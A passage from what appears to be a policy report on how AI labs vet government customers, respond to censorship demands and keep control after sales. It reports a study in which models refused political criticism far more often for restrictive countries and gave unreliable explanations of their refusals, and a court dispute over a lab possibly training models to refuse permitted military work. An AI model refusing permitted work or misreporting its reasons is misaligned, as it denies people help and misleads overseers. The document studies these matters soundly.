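The lab should hold the order, and refuse it if the reseller will not name the client by a fixed date. Resellers sometimes have an honest reason for secrecy because they fear the vendor will bypass them and sell to the client directly. To address this, the lab can promise in writing not to do so for two years, and share the client's name only with its reviewer. If the client is a university, the lab can approve the order once the university confirms the purpose, opens its own account and agrees not to pass on access. If the client is the ministry, the answer for the ministry applies.

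Because the three customers would use identical software, a product review alone would have given them all the same result. A country blacklist would have excluded the newspaper.

### Why a single score misleads

Many risk forms rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. With the newspaper's order, the classifier will almost certainly delete some harmless comments (likelihood 5), which does little damage (severity 2). There is also a small chance (likelihood 2) that the police obtain the records and jail a commenter (severity 5).

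- Deleted comments: 5 × 2 = 10
- Jailed commenter: 2 × 5 = 10

This form gives the two harms the same score, and a lab that escalates only scores of 12 or more would overlook both. But two years in prison cannot be undone, while the editor can restore a comment the same afternoon.

The tie also depends on an arbitrary choice of severity labels. The numbers 1 to 5 only rank harms, so scoring prison 5 and a deleted comment 2 does not mean that prison is two and a half times as bad. A reviewer could just as reasonably label the five levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The order would stay the same, but the deleted comments would score 5 × 3 = 15 and the jailed commenter 2 × 100 = 200.

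Small chances of harm also add up over a year of sales. If each of 50 unrelated orders has a 2% chance of sending someone to prison, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Irreversible mistakes accumulate because the lab cannot repair them as it can others.

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) measures the scale, scope and likelihood of harm numerically, but judges remediability separately instead of combining everything into a single total. Remediability is separate because it depends on the organisation using the model, not on the model's output. When the method was tried on five language models in political journalism, for example, judging remediability included considering whether an editor would catch a false statement before publication. A classifier could likewise have the same error rate at the newspaper and the ministry, although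 only the newspaper would correct its errors.

A lab should therefore keep its ratings of severity and likelihood in separate columns. An order that could credibly lead to grave and irreversible harm should get a full review, even if the harm is unlikely. Likelihood then helps the reviewer choose conditions. For instance, removing account numbers from the newspaper's data makes it much harder for the police to use the lab's records against a commenter. For risks to people's rights, BSR rejects the common business practice of setting a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that a company accepts without acting on it.

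### Consulting people at risk

The people who can best explain a customer's order are often people who could be imprisoned because of it. For example, a journalist may know that the police use "unlicensed gathering" to describe a vigil for dead protesters. But an email from a foreign AI company could draw police attention to the journalist.

The lab should first consult people outside the country, such as exiled journalists, academics and international rights groups, and let them judge whether it is safe to approach anyone inside. Anyone inside who agrees to talk should choose the channel. The lab should keep their name out of the customer database, because salespeople can search it and a court might order the lab to disclose it. Some countries punish groups that take foreign money, so the lab should ask whether a fee would put them at risk before offering one.

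A lab rarely needs to show the contract to the people it consults about a customer's country. It can show them translated category names and a few invented posts, then ask whom the policy would catch, what happened to the last people accused of the same thing, and who in the government would see the results. The lab should ask at least two people with no connection to each other, because an exile group can have rivals and a political programme of its own.

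A ministry may require a confidentiality agreement before it reveals its policy. Such an agreement can prevent the lab from consulting anyone outside, so the lab should insist on a clause that lets it talk to outside advisers. It should also tell the people it consulted what it decided, if it can do so safely. They took a risk to help, and if the lab declines the sale, they may need to prepare for another supplier to provide the tool.

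### Who can stop a sale?

One named executive outside the sales department should be able to block any flagged order. Only the board should be able to overrule that decision, and it should give its reasons in writing. The board alone should also decide what the review covers, because Sandvine's executives made their committee much less useful by removing censorship from its scope.

The veto also has to survive budget cuts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Retreat or respect* describes a "silent retreat" by companies that have quietly cut human rights staff and programmes. A simple safeguard is to hold flagged orders whenever the post with the veto is vacant, which gives the sales department a reason to want it filled.

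An executive whose job is to refuse sales may refuse too many. BSR warns that places with poor human rights records may also have the most to gain from a product, and that a "high risk" assessment need not lead to refusal. The executive should therefore give written reasons for refusals as well as approvals, and an outside reviewer should examine a sample of both each year.

Sales incentives can distort the assessment before an order reaches this executive. Suppose a salesperson will earn a 5% commission, or $100,000, if the lab approves a $2 million contract with a ministry. They can influence the decision without lying by writing "online safety" on the form and not asking what the ministry means by it.

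The OECD recommends building responsible conduct into performance incentives for sales teams and resellers. Paying full commission on refused orders would reward people for finding bad customers, so a lab could instead reduce a salesperson's target in proportion to the time they spent on a flagged order, and take back commission if they hid something they knew. It should never pay reviewers according to sales.

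### Democracies, blacklists and child protection

An elected government can have a police unit that spies on protesters. The State Department advised companies to examine the specific agency wherever appropriate, which is often easier in a democracy because courts, auditors and newspapers leave a record. A lab should refuse a unit that has repeatedly defied the courts, even if the country scores well on every index. American labs need to take particular care because the guidance applies only to foreign customers, so a lab that relied on it alone would never examine an American police department.

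Country blacklists like AppLogic's work best as a presumption against selling to the security services, censors and communications ministries of the listed countries. A blacklist applied to every customer also cuts off hospitals, universities and the remaining independent newspapers. The lab should review the list at least once a year and after any coup or disputed election.

**Child-protection orders** are harder to assess when they also cover political speech. A government might ask for one system to detect child abuse material and "content that corrupts the civic values of minors". Refusing the whole order could leave children unprotected, but accepting it would help to censor politics. BSR's "counterbalancing" method for rights in tension is useful here. Under this method, a lab applies the aim, necessity and proportionality conditions of Article 19(3), and also checks whether the restriction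 avoids discrimination and whether the core of the restricted right can be preserved in another way.

Detecting abuse images easily passes the assessment, but the civic category fails because protecting children from abuse does not require hiding political opinions from them. The lab should supply only a model trained to detect abuse material, with no field in which an official can write another policy. The police have a legitimate reason to identify someone who uploads such material, so a blanket ban on logs would be wrong. The system can keep account details for confirmed matches only and release them under a court order. If the government will not accept abuse detection without the civic category, the lab should decline the sale.

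### Thousands of small accounts

Most customers of a hosted service never speak to a salesperson. If a lab has 30,000 self-service accounts and a full review takes four hours, reviewing them all would take 120,000 hours, or a year's work for about 60 people. If automatic rules flag 1% of the accounts for full review, one person could do the reviews in 1,200 hours.

A lab should base its checks on what a customer requests, since it is easy to give a false name. A new customer could get the standard categories and a modest daily limit after answering a few questions. The lab would run know-your-customer checks on anyone who requests very large volumes, custom political categories, account-number fields or a local copy. The OECD's measures against misuse include both limits on use and restrictions on particular features.

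A ministry could split its work among 50 small accounts to stay below the limit. The lab can look for accounts that share payment cards or internet addresses, or that have identically worded policies. AI can help with the search, and the OECD suggests using it to scan news and reports for early warnings about business partners. A person should still read the results, because they can be full of favourable coverage from state media.

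Identity checks also create risks. An exiled newspaper may reasonably hesitate to send its editor's passport to a company that could be hacked or ordered by a court to hand it over. BSR advises companies to look for the harm their own precautions can do. The lab could ask for identity documents only when an account requests a risky feature, and delete the copies after checking them.

### What labs publish about their vetting

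The best-known rules AI labs have published about whom they will serve concern identity, location and ownership, so checking a buyer against them would not show whether it had jailed its critics. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a requirement that organisations present a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through its developer service. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, such as China, wherever that organisation is located.

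Anthropic has gone further on government use by forbidding customers to use its models to identify content for a government to censor, which would rule out the communications ministry's order. In 2024, it announced that it could relax some of its rules for selected government agencies if it judged the contract and safeguards adequate, but it kept the ban on censorship. A lab with such rules still has to find out what a customer intends, and it cannot use them to screen the users of downloadable models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

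The State Department recommended that companies report publicly on their human rights due diligence at least once a year, including credible complaints and how they resolved them. A lab could do this without naming customers by publishing how many orders it flagged, refused and approved with conditions, broken down by region and type of buyer. Outsiders would learn more from this breakdown than they did from NSO's single total for rejected business.

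## What should a lab do when a government wants the model itself to refuse?

The ministry in the earlier examples wanted a classifier to sort people's posts. A government may also ask a lab to make the model itself refuse some questions from citizens or give the official answers. China requires this of its own developers. The clearest reported case involving an American lab comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

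### OpenAI and G42

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, Semafor, 6 February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the UAE. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An investment company that G42 backs had bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. Under the State Department's guidance, the chairman's security post would be a red flag, and the investment gives OpenAI a commercial reason to overlook it.

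OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor only that the company was designing the fine-tuned version for the UAE government to use. The more worrying details came from unnamed people familiar with the project, who said the model would accommodate the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were still unsettled in February, so this was a customer's reported hope, not a known feature.

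OpenAI would also keep offering the public version of ChatGPT in the UAE, adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when a restriction applied. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day, contains two sets of promises about such adaptations. The first applies wherever the company's models run, and rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and "eroding participation in civic processes". The second covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, where localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will say in each affected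 response what type of information is missing and why, and will also identify anything it has added. OpenAI has separately promised never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose.

The stronger promises may not cover a version that the UAE government runs for its own purposes, because it is not clearly a consumer product. The ban on eroding civic participation does cover it, but OpenAI does not explain whether a model that declines to criticise a ruler would violate that ban.

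Nobody outside the project seems to know what became of it. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of several agreements in Abu Dhabi, including a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), which carries the state news agency's account, mentions neither a localised ChatGPT nor any limits on content. It does describe a government project that checks permit applications against regulations, starting with food imports. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials make the final decisions. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), an Abu Dhabi official says the partnership began early in the year. That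 timing fits the date of Semafor's report but does not link the two projects.

OpenAI's business and education customers in the UAE can now have their prompts processed entirely on chips inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. This affects any later dispute because local processing gives a government equipment it can seize or switch off, as the phone companies' masts did.

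### Refusals that nobody is known to have ordered

A model may decline political requests even if no government has asked for this. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research.

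The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The study also asked for opinions and for content that justified or joked about violence. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

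| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% | Yes |
| Opinion on a leader or institution | 41% | 41% | No |
| Content referring to violence | 94% | 92% | No |

AEI, an American think tank, pointed out that China's rate for the flyers and limericks was 45%. The gap appeared only when someone asked for criticism, so the models were not more cautious about restrictive countries in general.

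The Board also used a statistical model to account for differences between the AI models, the places and the targets of the criticism. The Board found that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 8.63 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.10. If an AI model refuses 14% of requests about permissive places, its odds are 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.16. Multiplying by 8.63 gives odds of 1.4, or a refusal rate of 58%. The ends of the interval would give 31% and 82%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The overall average rose only to 34% partly because some AI models refused very little.

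Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The report's text and tables give different figures for several of the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, so their individual rates are less reliable.

### Why the study cannot show the cause

The Board saw only the models' answers, and the pattern in them could have several causes. Online text about the Thai king often comes with warnings about prosecution, and a model might learn the association. The people or written guidelines that shape a model's later training might favour caution. A company might also have deliberately added a restriction, with or without pressure from a government.

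Protesting is more dangerous in the restrictive countries, so a model that has learned to protect users from harm could refuse for that reason rather than because of the law. Some of the opinion answers support this explanation. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 133 of 232 responses (57%) mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive governments. Law alone also doesn't easily explain why Taiwan, a free society, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Its dispute with China may make the subject seem sensitive even though its own law allows the criticism.

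Asking models why they refuse does not help, because the Board warns that their explanations are unreliable but sound like factual accounts. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one refusal said it could not criticise "any other political leader" in a protest context either. It then produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A lab could learn more by giving the same prompts to copies of its model saved before and after each stage of training. Outsiders usually do not have these copies.

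The test was also narrow. The researchers wrote in English, used seven prompts, switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly. Refusal rates may therefore differ in the companies' own apps. They may have changed since the test, because developers update their models often.

Even so, the researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address to models that ran mostly in the United States. No Thai or Saudi law applied to a user in Australia. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who may get less help with a flyer about events in China than other protesters would get with one about Chile. A social network can hide a post in just one country, but a refusal trained into a model's weights applies wherever the model is used. Businesses that build products on the model may pass the refusal on to their customers without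 noticing.

### Five ways to respond

Suppose a government tells a lab that its chatbot must not help anyone organise attacks on a minority and must not criticise the ruling family. The lab should separate the two demands, as it would with a mixed classifier order. A narrow rule against incitement can pass the Article 19(3) test, but the ban on criticising the ruling family fails it however the lab complies. A lab can apply the test even in a country that has not joined the Covenant, such as the UAE.

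The OECD advises companies to announce their commitment to human rights widely and to negotiate over it before deployment. A lab has the most leverage then because the government does not yet have the product. If the law changes later, the OECD wants companies to encourage the government to meet its human rights obligations.

A lab that declines the market takes no part in the restriction. The OECD treats this as a last resort for places where a company cannot respect human rights. Declining also deprives people of a tutor, translator or coding assistant, including many who would never have asked about politics. The lab can often decline only part of the market. For instance, it could refuse to build the government's special version but still sell the ordinary one to hospitals and businesses.

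If the lab complies only within the country, it at least protects people elsewhere. It can apply a run-time filter to users there instead of training the refusals into the global model. If it fine-tunes a separate copy, it should keep that copy's answers out of the training data for other models, since Cyberey and Evans found political refusals in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The lab could run the Oversight Board's prompts on the global model before and after the change, which would help to show whether the restriction had spread to it. A geographic limit is part of making the incitement rule proportionate, but limiting the rule about the ruling family in the same way still leaves the violation in place for the people who live under that family.

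**Notifying users** makes either form of compliance less harmful. The Oversight Board recommends that a notice identify the country and the restriction. A useful notice might read: "This answer omits criticism of the ruling family because of article 12 of the country's media law." The software that applies the restriction should produce this text, because the model might invent a reason. Abu Dhabi's permit system already traces each assessment to the rule behind it, so at least some government software can provide this information.

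Notices telling users that an answer has been restricted work better for refusals than for slanted answers. A user who sees that something is missing can look elsewhere, but one who reads a fluent paragraph presenting the official view as fact has no reason to. If a lab complies at all, it should therefore have the model refuse openly rather than give a slanted answer. The lab should not record who received a notice, because the police could use a list of people who asked about, for example, the ruling family. If the government forbids notices, the lab has a strong reason to refuse the whole arrangement, because users can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

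A lab can also challenge the order. It can ask the government to justify the restriction in writing under each Article 19(3) condition, appeal to a court, and seek help from its home government. This follows the OECD's advice closely, but success depends on the courts. In a country where judges do not rule against the royal family, a challenge may achieve only a delay and a written record. The lab also has to consider whether local staff could face retaliation.

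Offering the unmodified model best protects users' right to information because it adds no restrictions. The government may then block the service, fine the company or arrest its employees. A lab that serves the country from abroad usually risks only a block, which makes the censorship visible. But the Oversight Board's results suggest that an unmodified model may already refuse to criticise the ruler, so a lab that chooses this option still needs to test its model and correct unintended refusals.

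The lab's best choice on the incitement rule is to comply within the country and give notice. It should challenge the rule about the ruling family, offer the unmodified model from abroad if it can, and otherwise decline. The case for complying with the second rule depends on whether a restricted service, which Google has tried offering, would do more good than none.

### Google's search service in China

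People in China could reach Google's American search site before 2006, but the national firewall made it slow and sometimes unavailable. In January 2006, Google opened google.cn, which removed results that the authorities would not tolerate. The company told users when it had removed results and kept its uncensored Chinese-language site running. It did not offer email or blogging from servers in China, because the police could demand private data stored there.

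The government did not give Google a complete list of sites to remove. According to Clive Thompson's 2006 article in *The New York Times Magazine*, Google's engineers built their own list by checking from a computer inside China which sites the firewall blocked. A 2008 Citizen Lab study by Nart Villeneuve compared Google with Microsoft, Yahoo and the Chinese search engine Baidu. The sites they removed overlapped very little, which suggested the companies were making many of the choices themselves. Foreign search engines gave people in China access to more information, but the missing sites were often the only alternative sources on sensitive subjects.

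In January 2010, Google disclosed that hackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it was no longer willing to censor its search results, and in March it redirected google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. China's firewall still blocked many results for mainland users, and Google lost much of its market share to Baidu.

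Neither four years of compliance nor leaving persuaded the government to loosen its controls. Google's notices and its decision to keep personal data out of the country reduced the harm, and a lab could copy both. It should not copy Google's homemade list, because a lab that has to guess what a government wants may restrict more than any official would have put in writing. A lab should act only on specific written orders.

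### Does a restricted model help its users?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argues that working with non-democratic governments can encourage them to liberalise. In WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, he calls this a bet that "engagement is better than containment". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced a large data centre in the UAE, describes the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values".

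A more modest argument does not require the government to change. Most people ask a chatbot about homework, illness or work, and a capable model with a few forbidden subjects may serve them much better than a weak one. Their alternative could be a domestic model with more censorship and no notices. Albergotti thinks governments will find AI harder to control than social media in any case, because users can sometimes get around a model's restrictions and can run small open models on their phones.

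Critics answer that the lab is also helping the censor. An expert quoted in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* says that a government that does not protect free expression is not democratising AI. If you supply such a government, the expert argues, "you are helping consolidate control" over people's civil and political rights. Just Security warns that national AI programmes in authoritarian countries could worsen existing threats to free expression and add to efforts to cut whole countries off from the global internet.

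Albergotti notes that only the United States and China can build the most advanced models, so a lab that tunes one to a monarchy's views gives the monarchy something it could not easily make itself. The government also gains legitimacy, because citizens may trust an answer from a famous American chatbot more than the same answer from the state news agency. Other governments can then cite the deal when they ask for similar changes.

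Which side is right depends on what people would use without the restricted model. In the UAE, OpenAI said it would keep offering the global ChatGPT, so residents would not be left with a worse product if there were no government version. That greatly weakens the main argument for building political restrictions into the government version. The argument would be stronger in a country that had blocked every foreign model but would admit one with a short, public list of exclusions. Even there, the lab should set a date to check whether the list has grown and decide in advance how much growth would make it leave.

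It also matters who uses the government version and for what. A press officer may reasonably want a tool that drafts statements in line with official policy, since readers know a government statement gives the government's view. Tuning a model to the local dialect raises even fewer problems. But if a model tuned to official policy answers pupils' questions about political prisoners, the government is controlling what they can learn. The five-year agreement covers education, though nothing published shows that it includes a politically tuned model.

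### What should labs disclose?

Each notice tells one user about one answer, so outsiders also need to know what governments have asked for across the whole service. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to explain how they respond to government demands at every stage, from training to changes after release, and to publish their policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. It also wants notices to cover informal pressure. An official can pressure a company without issuing an order, for example by mentioning its licence renewal.

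A useful report would include, for each demand:

- the country, the public body and the law it relied on, or the fact that it cited none
- the subjects involved, and whether the government wanted a refusal, a different answer or information about users
- whether the lab changed the training data, the weights, the system prompt or a filter, and in which countries the change applies
- whether the lab complied, narrowed the demand, challenged it or refused, and whether it told users

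Besides counting demands, the lab should estimate how many conversations each restriction affects, because a single instruction about the ruling family can alter millions of answers, while a request to remove a web page affects one page. The lab should also publish test results from before and after each change. It should list restrictions that it adopted in anticipation of a demand, since a report limited to formal orders would have missed most of Google's list.

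Google, Meta and X publish some information about government requests to remove content from their search and social media services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for user data. None of the six developers in the Oversight Board's study appears to report regularly on government demands to change what its models say. A lab that has never received such a demand could start by saying so every six months, so that outsiders would notice if the statement disappeared.

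## What control does a lab keep after a sale?

The conditions a lab attaches to an approved order, such as a ban on political categories, matter only if the lab can detect violations and act on them. Both depend largely on where the model runs. The OECD suggests that a company can keep leverage after a sale by restricting services the AI system needs, such as customer support, updates and servers, but this gives a lab no leverage over a ministry that needs none of them.

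| Route | What the lab can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service on the lab's servers | Policies, posts and verdicts, unless it has promised not to look at or keep them | The model, filters and permitted categories, at any time | All access, immediately |
| Private cloud: an isolated space in a cloud company's data centre | Usually billing, volumes and features used, but not content | New versions, which the customer may be able to postpone | The subscription, though the customer may copy its data first |
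| On-site installation | What the customer reports or an auditor finds | Nothing, unless the customer installs a new version | Support and updates, while the old copy keeps working |
| Open weights | Nothing about individual users | Later releases only | The download page, but not the copies |

These are typical arrangements, but the details of a contract can move a customer from one row to another. Anthropic supplied the US Department of Defense with Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic still had about as little control as it would over an on-site installation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A monitoring program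 scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. A lab should ask about each of these powers separately before it agrees to a "cloud" deployment.

### Releasing open weights

A lab has hardly any leverage over people who already hold a model's weights, because they can run the model without any connection to the lab. The lab has to use its leverage before release, when it can still decide what to publish.

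The lab can begin by testing the misuse it fears. It could have the classifier apply an insult law to several hundred invented posts in the languages of countries that jail critics, then count how many jokes it flags. If it flags most of them, the lab could release a version with fixed categories and run the version that follows any written policy only on its own servers. The OECD also describes staged release, in which a company widens access gradually as evidence about the risks emerges. Either precaution can hinder legitimate users. An exiled newspaper, for example, may want to run a flexible classifier on its own computer because it doesn't trust anyone else's server.

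A licence can help against people who worry about being sued. If it forbids political censorship, the lab can sue an offending company in a country that has independent courts and where the company has assets, or ask a hosting site to remove an adapted copy. A software firm's lawyers may also stop the firm from building a censorship product. But a licence does not help the lab find out who is breaking it, and a ministry has little to fear from a lawsuit in its own country's courts. Meta's licence for Llama lists forbidden uses, yet the code of the Chinese monitoring tool that OpenAI found named Llama as its model. The Apache 2.0 licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does not restrict what people use the model for.

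### Contract terms and audits

Suppose the communications ministry accepts the narrower order, for a hosted classifier that detects only child abuse material and incitement to violence. A clause against "misuse" would invite an argument about what the word means. The contract should instead set conditions whose breach someone could observe:

- **Use:** the ministry may use the two categories, with their definitions attached, and nothing else, whatever local law permits.
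- **Custom categories:** only the lab can add or edit one, and it reviews each request as a new order.
- **Logging:** the ministry sends no account numbers with ordinary posts, and the system deletes text after a fixed number of days. Confirmed abuse images follow the separate court-order procedure.
- **Audit:** an independent auditor can inspect the policy's history and a random sample of flagged posts at short notice.
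- **Suspension:** the lab can suspend the service on credible evidence, without first winning a lawsuit.
- **Transfer:** the same terms bind any agency or company that takes over the system.

A small audit sample can miss misuse. If one flag in 200 concerns a political post, an auditor who reads 200 random flags has a 37% chance of seeing none of them (0.995²⁰⁰). Reading 600 reduces that chance to about 5%. These figures assume that the ministry hands over complete records, but a ministry that is breaking the contract has good reason to withhold some. Refusing the auditor access should therefore be a ground for suspension in itself.

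### Monitoring a customer without spying on its users

The lab can detect misuse most reliably by reading the posts the customer sends it. But the people who wrote those posts never agreed to let a foreign company read them, and a government could demand any copies the lab keeps.

A lab can avoid much of the conflict between detecting misuse and protecting privacy by monitoring the policy instead of the posts. A ministry's list of forbidden subjects contains no citizen's private messages, so reviewing it doesn't invade the privacy of the people the ministry censors, even if the ministry wants the list kept secret. On a hosted service, the lab can record every change to the policy and test the current version on invented posts. If the system flags a harmless joke about the president, the lab has evidence of misuse without reading anyone's posts. It can also watch for changes in totals, such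 as a sudden rise in flags before an election.

When these checks flag a possible problem, a trained reviewer may need to see some real posts. The lab should remove names first, limit the sample, record who looked at it and delete it afterwards. None of this works for an on-site installation unless the customer cooperates.

### Complaints, suspension and updates

People flagged by a classifier may notice misuse before the lab does, but they usually don't know which lab made the classifier. A complaint channel is of little use to them unless the lab publishes which public bodies use its tools. The lab should accept complaints in local languages and through lawyers or exile groups, and it should never give a complainant's name to the customer. A blogger, for example, cannot prove how the police found a post, so the lab should run its own checks whenever a complaint is plausible.

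If the checks confirm misuse, the lab can often start by disabling only the part of the service that causes harm. For example, it could turn off one category while child abuse detection continues. The OECD advises companies to decide in advance what would trigger such a step and who can order it. It also recommends strict conditions for switching a harmful system back on, including testing that ideally involves outsiders, so a ministry's promise to stop the misuse would not be enough.

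**Withdrawing updates** is slower. Without them, a text classifier becomes less useful as people invent new nicknames for the president, but this may take months. Yemen's filters declined in a similar way after Websense stopped updating them. The lab should stop sending new vocabulary and features before it stops sending security fixes, because an insecure system could expose the people whose posts it holds.

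### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the system let officers play back and analyse the content of millions of calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. A review the company announced in May 2025 had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

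Microsoft then ordered a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. The company and the firm examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, but did not open the Israeli defence ministry's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, showing that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. He thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

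Those commitments are a sensible default, since few hospitals or newspapers would use a cloud company that read their files. But in this case the customer was a surveillance agency, and its files contained other people's phone calls. By not opening them, the company protected the agency's secrecy at least as much as anyone's privacy.

The suspension ended Microsoft's part in the project but probably not the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before the suspension, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that losing the services did not harm operations. The source had an obvious reason to say so, but the early move makes the claim plausible.

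In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its inquiry and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It promised closer review of national security contracts before signing, periodic checks when circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously. It still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

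Microsoft also promised to examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. Davies and Abraham report that the inquiry looked at whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. An AI lab could face the same problem if the only employees who know what a customer is doing also have loyalties to that customer, or are not allowed to discuss its secrets with headquarters. At least one person at headquarters should have the clearance to supervise them.

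### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Microsoft enforced a limit that its customer had accepted. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about whether the customer would accept any limits. In autumn 2025, the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

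Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The department replied that no vendor should hold a veto over lawful operations. It later argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic because the company might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model.

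On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

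Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that its models would run only in the cloud with its own safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Outsiders cannot judge that without seeing how the safeguards work. In principle, though, OpenAI has more control through safeguards it operates itself than Anthropic had through a contract clause it could not enforce.

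Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict:

| Court | Decision | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | The presidential order, the ban on contractors and one designation were unlawful | The government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded the procurement law |
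| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | The other designation was lawful, by two votes to one | The department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco relied heavily on Anthropic's lack of control. A company that cannot reach a deployed model cannot sabotage it during an operation, and the department tests each new model before using it. Lin also noted that a senior official had told Anthropic by email the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close". The judges in Washington were more concerned about what Anthropic could do before delivery. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that the company might design Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

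This reasoning could affect every lab that sells models to the US military. Refusals trained into a model are the main limit a lab can still impose after it gives up control of the servers. A lab that wants to rely on these refusals should describe them openly and let the customer test them before signing, so that nobody can mistake them for sabotage.

The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court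 has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### Is "all lawful use" a good standard?

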